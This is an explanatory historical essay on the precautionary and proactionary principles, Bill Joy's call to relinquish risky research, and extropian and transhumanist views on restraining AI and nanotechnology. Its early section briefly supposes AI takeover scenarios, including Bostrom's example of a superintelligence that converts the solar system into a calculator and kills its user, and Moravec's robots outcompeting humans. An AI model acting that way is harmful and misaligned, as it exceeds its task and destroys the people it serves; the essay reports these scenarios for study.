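# The precautionary and proactionary principles in the 2000s, and early views on restraining AI

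## Risky technologies and calls to give them up around 2000

The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle are rival rules for governing technologies whose dangers are still uncertain. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that share the idea that scientific uncertainty about a harm is no reason to delay protection against it. The proactionary principle comes from one philosopher, Max More, who began writing it in 2004. It puts the freedom to innovate first and requires those who want a restriction to justify it and account for what would be lost. While the two competed through the 2000s, a small number of people started to write about artificial intelligence as a possible danger to human survival. Several of them took the danger seriously but opposed banning or regulating the research. Some of these writers belonged to the same circle as More.

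### The technologies in dispute

Around 2000 the arguments centred on genetically modified crops, human enhancement, nanotechnology and general AI. The crops had spread furthest. The US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 of them for unlimited release, and more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn contained genes from other forms of life, according to figures from Amory and Hunter Lovins cited in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000). The Lovinses feared that genetic engineering adapted plants for economic rather than evolutionary success. Others worried about moving genes between species, and much of the public disliked the idea of eating unlabelled genetically modified food. One argument for the crops was golden rice, a variety with built-in vitamin A, which one newspaper columnist expected to reach the poor "unless the Luddites win".

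Human enhancement means using medicine and genetics for more than curing disease, such as lengthening life, sharpening memory or choosing the traits of children. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, collected the main objections. Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics, thought that mastery over human nature would take the meaning out of the life cycle, sex, eating and work. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared for an undefined quality that all humans share and on which, in his view, their equal rights rest. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a law to make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity, because they expected ordinary humans and a new "posthuman" species to enslave or kill one another. These critics worried about medical side effects, but according to Bostrom they worried more that the technology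 might succeed than that it might fail.

The nanotechnology that people feared was still hypothetical. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler had described molecule-sized machines, called assemblers, that would build almost any product atom by atom. They were supposed to bring cheap solar power, a clean environment and cures for most diseases. But people feared that self-copying machines would escape, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, an outcome known in the field as "gray goo". The chemist Richard Smalley argued that non-biological assemblers were impossible, and mainstream nanotechnology researchers, whose field drew billions of dollars in research money by 2005, distanced themselves from Drexler's claims.

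General AI was just as hypothetical. The term means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, not just one, such as playing chess. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that moment came to be called the "Singularity".

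People's fears about AI varied. The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured robot industries that would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described a programming mistake in which somebody asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

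### Joy's article

The best-known call to give up some of this research came from Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In October 1999 he gave a short talk on the subject at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*. *Wired* ran a much longer version in April 2000. Joy traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and came away with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book. One passage described people gradually becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but found some merit in the reasoning.

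Joy's case rested on self-replication. A bomb goes off only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a nanoscale machine might copy itself, and the copies might make more. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying was a nuisance that at worst took down a machine or a network. In genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortened to GNR, it would cause physical damage.

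Joy contrasted genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale programmes. Joy expected GNR to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so small groups or individuals could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, largely for military ends, while companies were developing GNR for profit, in small steps that each looked sensible. He thought computers would be about a million times as powerful by 2030, which would make an intelligent robot possible, and that a breakthrough in molecular assemblers was likely within twenty years.

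Joy considered two other responses before settling on relinquishment. He thought that leaving Earth would abandon most people, and that the same problems might follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, seemed to him about as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against, because a shield could itself attack the biosphere. He defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

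Joy insisted that he was no Luddite, and he thought golden rice was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He did not list the research he would stop, and wrote that people would first have to agree on what they wanted and where they were headed. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, followed by the international conventions of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons. To check compliance, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", both in cyberspace and at physical sites, with new protection for companies' intellectual property. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them. Joy admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and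 freedom of action and would meet strong resistance.

### Relinquishment, moratorium, regulation and liability

Relinquishment is one of several ways to restrain a technology, and later arguments depend on which one a writer means. Relinquishing a technology means deciding not to develop it, with no date for resuming. A moratorium also stops the work, but only for a set period or until some condition is met, such as a defence becoming available.

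Regulation allows work on a technology to continue under rules such as approval before release, labels, inspections and limits on use. Bostrom wrote that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach involving self-replicating nanobots could be fatal to humanity. He also considered a case that combines these measures, in which a leading laboratory has just built the first assembler and dangerous replicators look much easier to make than a defence against them. Bostrom wanted states to keep the technology from spreading until the defence was in place. They would not have to ban assemblers, but they would have to limit their uses temporarily and monitor compliance, and as a last resort they might use force against a country that refused to join.

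Liability after the fact lets developers proceed without permission but makes them pay for any harm that follows. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. In a footnote, Joy cited a paper on nanotechnology by David Forrest, who argued that no developer could ever cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere, so in theory a strict liability rule would mean that nobody should start developing the technology. Joy concluded that this left government regulation as the only protection, which he found "not a comforting thought".

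Bostrom called risks of harm that size existential risks. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), which gives six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

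Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster includes outcomes short of extinction. A humanity that survived but could never develop further would count, and he included a permanent halt to technology as one such case. The definition of risk also covers dangers that are physically impossible, if people cannot rule them out with what they know. His example was the first atomic test, in 1945. Some of the bomb's builders had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed that it could not, but Bostrom held that the test had been an existential risk at the time.

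### Transhumanists and extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Its supporters formed a loose, largely online movement. In early 1998, Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for supporters across the political spectrum. The Transhumanist Declaration, one of the association's founding documents, favoured openness to new technology over attempts to ban it. A 2002 version named two tragedies to avoid: losing the benefits through "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and the extinction of intelligent life through a disaster or war involving advanced technology.

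The extropians were an older and more distinctive group within this movement. Max More and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, gives the print run as 50 copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference in 1994, and Drexler also spoke there. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The mailing list probably mattered more than the magazine or the conferences. Bostrom recalled that the postings varied in quality, "putting it mildly", but thought the best were far ahead of anything in print on the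 implications of future technologies.

The extropians disagreed among themselves about their politics. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) withdrew an earlier remark that extropianism included something like anarcho-capitalism, after More objected that libertarian doctrine had never been among its defining principles. Three years later, Goertzel nevertheless described the vast majority of extropians as radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. More's principles at first included "spontaneous order", which he later replaced with "open society". Bostrom read this as a step away from the movement's original libertarian flavour.

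Six people recur in what follows:

- Max More held a doctorate in philosophy and was president of the Extropy Institute in the late 1990s; Natasha Vita-More, his wife, led it by 2004.
- Ray Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind and was the author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book that had alarmed Joy.
- Nick Bostrom taught philosophy at Yale when he wrote his paper on existential risks.
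- Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger extropians, signed his 2001 message *Re: Keeping AI at bay* as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute grew out of discussions on a mailing list of his own, and its project was a "seed AI", a modest program able to rewrite its own code and so make itself smarter.
- Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, knew several extropians and wrote about them with a mixture of sympathy and alarm.
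- Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, was the dissenter among them on policy. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that the Singularity Institute had overlooked the political process in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered him on two mailing lists.

### From Joy to the proactionary principle

- April 2000: *Wired* publishes Joy's article. Readers had the printed issue by 13 March, when Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, wrote to the extropians list, surprised to find no reaction there yet. On 7 May the Extropy Institute's website carried a reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.
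- 2001: Yudkowsky completes a book-length plan for Friendly AI, his term for an advanced AI built to be and to stay benevolent. Its chapter on policy rejects both regulation and relinquishment and includes a reply to Joy.
- March 2002: Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, appears in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He had presented the paper at a nanotechnology gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and Bostrom's message of 12 May 2001 announced a draft to the extropians list. The published version thanks Joy, among others, for discussions.
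- February 2004: a press release from the Extropy Institute (2004) announces an online "Vital Progress Summit" for 15 to 29 February and promises a "ProActionary Statement". The statement had two targets: *Beyond Therapy*, the report of President Bush's bioethics council, and the use of the precautionary principle to turn people against biotechnology and medicine.

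## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle was about thirty years old when the Extropy Institute attacked it in 2004, and it had no agreed wording. Diplomats, campaigners and officials had each written versions of it. Some require very little of a government and others a great deal, so a valid objection to one version may not apply to another.

### From German clean-air law to UNESCO

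Authorities traditionally stepped in when a danger was imminent or certain. *The Idea of Precaution* (Rippe and Willemsen, 2018) describes how, towards the end of the twentieth century, environmental policymakers came to think that this was sometimes too late. They thought protection might have to start before anyone knew whether damage would occur or how likely it was.

West Germany was an early adopter of the precautionary principle. In the 1970s its forests were dying, and lawmakers who suspected air pollution banned some substances although the evidence against them was inconclusive. They called the rule behind the bans the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "precautionary principle", from *Vorsorge*, which means foresight or taking care in advance.

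Supporters pointed to cases in which waiting for proof had led to deaths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many people. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) uses the example of smoking. Many smokers died of lung cancer before scientists had conclusively demonstrated the link, while others had already quit because they found the growing evidence good enough.

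According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the principle first gained international recognition in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures to protect the environment. States must apply this approach widely, "according to their capabilities".

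The English text uses "precautionary approach", the German *Vorsorgegrundsatz*, which is closer to "principle", and the French *mesure de précaution* ("precautionary measure"). In negotiations over international declarations, the United States resisted "principle" because judges can overturn a decision that breaches a principle of law.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. They thought that most existing laws dealt with damage after it occurred and gave new products the benefit of the doubt. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains their agreed statement that when an activity threatens people's health or the environment, those in charge should take precautionary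 measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also agreed that whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

The European Commission published its communication on the precautionary principle in February 2000. The treaty then in force mentioned the principle only once, in connection with the environment, and did not define it. The Commission held that it also covered human, animal and plant health, and wanted to stop governments from using it as "a disguised form of protectionism". Under its guidelines, officials start with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. They must take account of a minority of scientists who see a danger, if those scientists are credible and reputable. They may then decide not to act, and any action they do take can be as limited as funding research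 or informing the public. The American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the document, according to edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*.

In 2005 a UNESCO advisory body, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), offered a compromise definition in response to critics of the earlier versions. The New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces it. People must act to prevent or reduce any "morally unacceptable harm" that their activities might cause, if the harm is scientifically plausible, even though it is still uncertain. COMEST counted a harm as morally unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate regard for the human rights of those affected.

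### Four parts of the principle

In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin found the same structure in the many published versions of the precautionary principle: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. He called threat, uncertainty, action and command the four dimensions of the principle. A version is more demanding if a smaller threat or weaker evidence triggers it, if it calls for more drastic action, or if it requires action instead of just permitting it.

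| Text | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Uncertainty "shall not" be a reason for delay |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures, after a study of the alternatives | Measures "should be taken" |
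| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Science cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion | Officials must respond, but may decide not to act |
| COMEST, 2005 | Morally unacceptable harm | Plausible but uncertain | Whatever avoids or diminishes the harm | Actions "shall be taken" |

The Rio wording is weaker than it first looks. A presentation by Hattingh points out its triple negative: *lack* of certainty is *not* a reason for *postponing* measures. This rules out only one reason for delay, so a government can still postpone a measure because it costs too much or because other problems are more urgent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds Rio weaker than Wingspread, which emphasizes taking measures. Supporters of the Wingspread text read it as an obligation. A newsletter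 reproduced in IATP's *The Precautionary Principle* divides it into four parts, beginning with a "duty to take anticipatory action to prevent harm".

Uncertainty is the hardest dimension to define, because none of the four texts gives a minimum probability or amount of evidence. Supporters also differed on how much evidence was needed. In the 1998 newsletter by Raffensperger and colleagues, the Science and Environmental Health Network's fact sheet requires "substantial scientific evidence of any kind", while Joel Tickner of the University of Massachusetts summarises the principle as "act based on suspicion rather than proof". A 1990 formulation that Hattingh quotes applies "even when there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

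COMEST's word "plausible" excludes pure speculation, but it need not mean probable. The philosopher David Resnik defended a duty to take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He thought a threat could be scientifically plausible even if people believed it would almost certainly never happen. Other philosophers treat precaution as a rule about belief that gives evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that weighing evidence this way would distort people's picture of the world. One reply is that the rule should apply only to regulators, whose job is to reduce harm, and not to scientists.

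Sandin's scheme leaves out part of the Wingspread statement. The participants also wanted an "open, informed and democratic" process that included the people who might be affected. This is a rule about how to decide, and it can be satisfied whatever the decision is.

### Severity, cost and the burden of proof

The practical differences between the versions are mostly about how bad the harm must be, whether the cost of protection matters, and who has to supply the evidence.

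The Rio Declaration's principle applies only to serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement covers any "harm", so a rash that clears up in a day would count. Rippe and Willemsen observe that the European Commission did not set a minimum severity either. The Commission asked whether the possible effects were compatible with the level of protection a society has chosen, and called the choice of that level "eminently political".

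The Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement has no such condition, and the Wingspread participants distrusted cost-benefit analysis because they thought it favoured new products. But the statement calls for a study of the full range of alternatives, including no action, and it is difficult to compare alternatives sensibly without considering what each would cost. The European Commission required officials to compare the short- and long-term consequences of acting and not acting. The comparison includes more than money, and protecting health carries more weight than economic considerations.

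The Rio Declaration does not mention the burden of proof, which in practice leaves it with whoever wants the restriction. The Wingspread Statement moves it to the proponent of the activity. Frederick Kirschenmann, a farmer who took part in the Wingspread conference, illustrated the difference in the newsletter by Raffensperger and colleagues, using a proposed US rule for organic farming. Under the rule, a farmer could have applied a highly soluble mined source of nitrogen, and would have had to stop or change the practice only after nitrate levels in a neighbouring well had risen over two or more crop years. Most private organic certifiers had not allowed such materials, so nobody had to wait for evidence of damage.

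The European Commission took a position between the two. Many countries already require approval before a company can sell drugs, pesticides or food additives. The Commission described this as reversing the burden of proof, since the law treats such products as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. For products that need no prior approval, officials could place the burden on the producer in a particular case, but the Commission wrote that this "cannot be made a general rule".

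People often sort the versions from weak to strong, with Rio at the weak end and Wingspread at the strong end, but severity, cost and burden of proof can vary separately. The Commission's version, like Wingspread's, has no fixed threshold of severity, but it requires counting costs and leaves the burden of proof mostly unchanged. A rule could also require developers to prove safety only where the damage would be irreversible.

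### Strict and active forms

*Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2003) divides the principle in another way, into a strict form and an active form. The strict form requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk. The active form requires people to choose less risky alternatives where these are available, and to take responsibility for potential risks. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a New York organisation that studied molecular manufacturing, the kind of atom-by-atom production that Drexler had proposed. Phoenix referred to the paper in Nanotechnology Now as "our own analysis".

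They tested both forms on gray goo. Scientists disagreed about whether it was possible, so the strict form would prohibit any research that might lead to it. Treder thought this would rule out almost all science, since nearly any research carries some risk. He also listed three dangers of doing nothing: pressing problems might go unsolved, less responsible people might develop the technology, and the world would understand it too poorly to deal with misuse. He didn't expect anyone to be able to enforce a permanent global ban, given the commercial and military interest. Phoenix predicted in Nanotechnology Now that an attempted shutdown would drive research underground and could create a black market.

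The active form led them to look for the least risky plan that could realistically work. They proposed a single development programme, with widespread but restricted use of the resulting manufacturing capability. Treder promised to publicise any safer plan that looked workable and to retract the proposal if someone found a fundamental flaw in it.

The distinction is useful, though it fits the published texts only loosely. Treder gave Rio as an example of the active form, but Principle 15 does not mention alternatives. The search for alternatives comes from Wingspread and the practical guides that followed it. For the strict form, he cited an article that described the principle as a limit on scientific exploration "when its impact is in doubt", and a remark by the biologist Mae-Wan Ho about genetically modified crops. Ho wanted developers to prove that the technology was safe, but those who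 did could go ahead, so her rule set a demanding burden of proof and did not require inaction.

A Massachusetts law of 1989 came closer to the active form than any of the declarations did. Tickner described it in the newsletter by Raffensperger and colleagues. Manufacturers that used more than set amounts of some 900 industrial chemicals had to study regularly how they could use less. They did not have to establish a safe level or adopt any particular alternative. Between 1990 and 1995, companies in the state reduced their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and their total use of the chemicals by 20%, and industry saved about $15 million. Tickner gave no comparison with other states, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the law.

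### An invented case: the nanoparticle sunscreen

In a hypothetical case, a company has developed a sunscreen containing a new nanoparticle. The sunscreen would prevent 500 cancers a year, but there is a 5% chance that the particle is toxic, in which case it would do lasting harm to 20,000 users. Three years of testing would show whether it is toxic. The setting is realistic. Bachmann (2007), in *Synthetic nanoparticles and the precautionary principle*, noted that more and more nanoproducts were coming onto the market without consumers' knowledge.

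*Rio.* Principle 15 concerns environmental damage, so strictly it would cover the sunscreen only if the particles washed off and harmed rivers or the sea. If a government applied the same wording to health, it could not refuse to act merely because nobody had proved that the particle is toxic, since lasting harm to 20,000 people is serious. Any measures it took would still have to be cost-effective. A warning label would probably qualify, as would testing the product while it was on sale. Rio neither requires nor forbids a three-year ban, which might not be cost-effective because the sunscreen would have prevented 500 cancers in each of those years.

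Under the Wingspread statement, the company bears the burden of proof, so it loses while the evidence is missing. The sunscreen raises a threat to human health, so precautionary measures should follow. The most natural result is that the company pays for the tests and keeps the product off the market until they are finished. But the outcome also depends on the alternatives. If hats, shade and older sunscreens would prevent most of the same cancers, waiting does little harm. If nothing else would prevent them, the company has an argument, at least under the fact sheet by Raffensperger and colleagues, which says proponents should show that a technology is "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative exists. The Wingspread statement itself gives no method for weighing the cancers prevented against the 5% chance.

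An absolute rule would forbid anyone to introduce a product before proving that it does no harm. The sunscreen would then be delayed for at least three years, regardless of how many cancers it could prevent. The result would be the same whether the chance of harm was 0.1% or 5%, and whether there was one possible victim or 20,000. The sunscreen can eventually be approved only because the example assumes that testing settles whether it is harmful. Real tests leave some doubt, since a harm may be too rare or too slow to show up in a trial, so under an absolute rule a company might wait forever.

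An official who followed the European Commission guidelines would have more discretion. A ban would be lawful if proportionate, but the official would first have to consider less restrictive options, such as provisional limits or advice to the people most at risk. The official would also have to review the measure when the test results came in.

The 5% figure makes this case simpler than most of those the principle was written for. Rippe and Willemsen explain that French and Italian specialists speak of "prevention" when the probability of damage is known and "precaution" when it is uncertain. With a real nanoparticle, regulators might have a few worrying animal studies but no known probability of harm.

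### Whether anyone demanded proof of no harm

When Max More argues against the principle, he quotes an absolute rule of this kind without naming a source. The rule is not in the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement, the European Commission's communication or the COMEST definition. The Commission rejected it, saying that precautionary measures "must not aim at zero risk, something which rarely exists". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that most experts do not think the principle calls for specific measures such as bans, or for reversing the burden of proof.

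The official wording closest to an absolute rule is in the World Charter for Nature of 1982. Under the charter, activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". The clause applies to activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, and their proponents should also show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Benefits would not matter under an absolute rule, and without these qualifications the wording would stop almost everything.

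Approval laws for medicines do not require absolute safety either. The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety before selling a drug, but regulators approve drugs with known side effects, so "safe" here means safe enough to use. Raffensperger and colleagues cited drug law as more precautionary than most environmental law, and in the same passage mentioned that patients must be told about risks and side effects.

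Some advocates went further than the official texts. When the Science and Environmental Health Network announced the Wingspread statement, it said that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which is close to the rule More quotes. Two months later, the network conceded in a fact sheet that "Hazards are a part of life" and allowed a technology to pass if it was necessary. Ho's standard for genetically modified crops, as Treder quotes it, was "safe beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law that does not require certainty. David Brower of Friends of the Earth wanted people to assume all technology guilty until proven innocent, but this slogan did not specify a standard of proof. Even Rippe and Willemsen, who put the burden of proof on developers, ask them to show only that serious damage is "extremely improbable or scientifically absurd".

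Opponents described the principle in more absolute terms than its supporters did. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reporting on the World Economic Forum of 2001, took it to forbid any action with even a remote chance of irreparable ecological damage, however great the advantages. More's unsourced rule resembles these descriptions and exaggerates a claim campaigners sometimes made. The Wingspread statement itself was a better target for More, because it put the burden of proof on innovators without specifying how much proof would be enough.

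## What the proactionary principle says

Max More kept revising the proactionary principle for almost ten years. He changed much of it, but every version included the burden of proof and the demand to count the losses a restriction would cause.

### The Vital Progress Summit

The proactionary principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held online in February 2004 and Natasha Vita-More chaired. The summit was meant to answer *Beyond Therapy*, a report that the bioethics council had published the previous October. In a release during the summit, the Extropy Institute (2004) accused "anti-biotech activists and Luddites" of misusing the precautionary principle. Vita-More said that nobody had the right to make others go into old age "crippled or feeble".

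The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* page lists thirteen keynote participants. Five came from biology and medicine: Aubrey de Grey of Cambridge, Gregory Stock and Roy Walford of UCLA, Lee Silver of Princeton and Michael West of Advanced Cell Technology. Robert Freitas had written a book on nanomedicine, and Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. The others were Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the journalist Ronald Bailey, the law professor Michael Shapiro, More and Vita-More. More later credited only ten of them as keynote participants and thanked the other three, Minsky, Silver and West, for their support. The list includes nobody from the bioethics council and no prominent defender of the precautionary principle, so the summit mostly brought together people who already agreed.

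At the Vital Progress Summit, the keynote participants wrote statements, a second group debated them, and everyone else could add comments. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) argued that calls for relinquishment persuade people by picturing future dangers released into today's unprepared world. He expected defences to improve along with the dangers, as they had with computer viruses, and wanted society to give defensive technologies its highest priority. More's principle does not give them this priority.

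The Extropy Institute had promised a "crisp and concise response" to the precautionary principle. In a July 2005 lecture on nanotechnology, printed the following year, More (2006) read out a paragraph as the "long version" of his response and said he was still working on a shorter one.

### From seven points to ten

Version 1.0 of More's *The Proactionary Principle*, marked as a draft for public comment, has seven points. It was public by mid-May 2004, when readers were discussing it under a post on the life-extension website Fight Aging!, *The Proactionary Principle* (2004). In version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, More said there were nine component principles but listed ten (More, 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*). That November he sent the extropians' mailing list an "almost-final version" (More, 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*) and said he was halfway through a book built around it.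 He made further changes in a version on his blog (More, 2008, *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*). A chapter published in 2013, also called *The Proactionary Principle*, reduced the ten components to five.

| Version | Components | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, spring 2004 | Seven | First public text |
| 1.2, July 2005 | Nine announced, ten listed | Adds openness, simplicity and a later review; describes forecasting methods in detail |
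| Draft, November 2005 | Ten | Merges two rules for ranking threats; adds respect for tradeoffs |
| March 2008 | Ten | Drops the priority for "human and other intelligent life"; restrictions must be as narrow as possible; reviews must come in time to correct mistakes |
| Chapter, 2013 | Five | Moves the burden of proof to a preamble; adds liability, restitution and the tracking of products in use |

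More's 2004 version of the principle applied only when somebody proposed a restriction. From July 2005 he described responsibilities for anyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. Under this version, a company launching a product also had to forecast the product's effects and consider its drawbacks, although the company still didn't bear the burden of proof.

### The ten components

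The list below follows the order and, roughly, the names of March 2008.

1. Guard the freedom to innovate. People may develop and use a technology unless someone makes a good enough case for restricting it. More put the burden of proof on those who propose the restriction but never specified how strong their case had to be.

2. Use the best objective methods. Decision makers should rely on science instead of public alarm, explain how they reached their forecasts, and choose experts who have no stake in the outcome. They should also appoint a devil's advocate, a person who prepares and presents the case against the plan. In his lecture, More (2006) called this an "amazingly effective procedure" that almost nobody used. The 2004 text had only one line on the subject, about available science and common biases in reasoning.

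3. Be comprehensive. Decision makers should compare all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. They should estimate the benefits lost by giving up a technology and ask what people would use in its place, since the substitute might be worse. Indirect and widely spread effects count too.

4. Embrace input. Everyone who might be affected should have their interests considered and a chance to contribute. This is close to the Wingspread participants' demand for an open and democratic process.

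5. Simplify. The methods should be no more complicated than necessary. In 2008 More added that this depends on the other components, several of which require quite complicated methods.

6. Prioritize and triage. This component ranks threats for people choosing among measures against side effects. Human health comes before the environment "within reasonable limits", immediate threats before remote ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible or lasting effects before passing ones. More did not explain what to do when two of these rules conflict, as they do when a hypothetical harm would be irreversible.

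7. Apply measures proportionally. Officials should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. If the activity also has benefits, they should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Any restriction should be in proportion to the harm and, since 2008, as narrow as it can be while still working. More (2010) gave the example of a patient who died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The US Food and Drug Administration's response set back the whole field by years, in his view, when it could have required better informed consent or extra safeguards and let research continue.

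8. Respect diversity in values. People care about different things and weigh them differently, so they should make their own informed choices where feasible. More added this component in November 2005. In his lecture that July he had already argued that poorer countries might reasonably accept some environmental damage for faster development, as richer countries had done decades earlier.

9. Treat risks symmetrically. A natural danger and a technological one deserve the same scrutiny, and the benefits of technology count in full. More's usual example was crops. Over about fifty years, plant breeders had used radiation or toxic chemicals to cause random mutations, and had sold between one and two thousand of the resulting varieties with hardly any regulation. Gene-spliced crops faced much heavier review even though, according to More, the technique was more precise. Both techniques are artificial,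 so the example shows regulators being easier on old methods than on new ones. It doesn't show them favouring nature.

10. Revisit and refresh. Each decision should come with a trigger for reviewing it. The 2005 versions required only that the review come late enough for conditions to have changed. In 2008 More added that it must also come "soon enough to take effective and affordable corrective action".

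The line More dropped in 2008 had been the first of the ranking rules. In the 2004 and 2005 versions, it put risks to "human and other intelligent life" before risks to other species. More never defined "other intelligent life", which could have meant intelligent machines, and gave no reason in the 2008 post for dropping the line. The old second rule, which puts "non-lethal threats to human health" above purely environmental ones, became the first, so the ranking no longer mentions threats to human life.

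### More's six charges against the precautionary principle

Version 1.0 contains six objections to the precautionary principle, and More repeated them unchanged in version 1.2. He described versions of the principle limited to serious or irreversible harm as weaker, noted that the Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures, and observed that different wordings shift the burden of proof "to different degrees". He still concluded that all versions were inadequate. COMEST, the UNESCO advisory body, had not yet published its definition when he wrote the objections, so they can be fairly compared only with Rio, the Wingspread statement, the European Commission's guidelines, and the absolute rule that More quoted without a source.

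More's first charge was that supporters of precaution imagine the worst a technology could do but assume that nothing terrible will follow from doing without it. The charge is true of the absolute rule, under which one imaginable disaster is enough to stop a product. It is partly true of Wingspread, which sets no minimum probability for a threat. Rio does not require anyone to assume the worst. The charge is not true of the Commission, whose officials must compare acting with not acting.

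The second charge, that precaution distracts from established dangers, is the hardest to answer. Money spent on a hypothetical poison cannot be spent on infections and famine. None of the texts includes a method for ranking dangers, so the objection applies to all of them, though less to Rio because of its limits on severity and cost. But a government could repair this omission by adopting a list of priorities alongside the principle.

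More also accused supporters of assuming that restrictions never harm anyone. He pointed out that richer countries have healthier citizens, so rules that slow the economy should eventually make people sicker. He did not estimate the size of this effect. The objection is sound against the absolute rule and partly sound against Wingspread, whose participants distrusted cost-benefit analysis. It applies little to Rio and not at all to the Commission.

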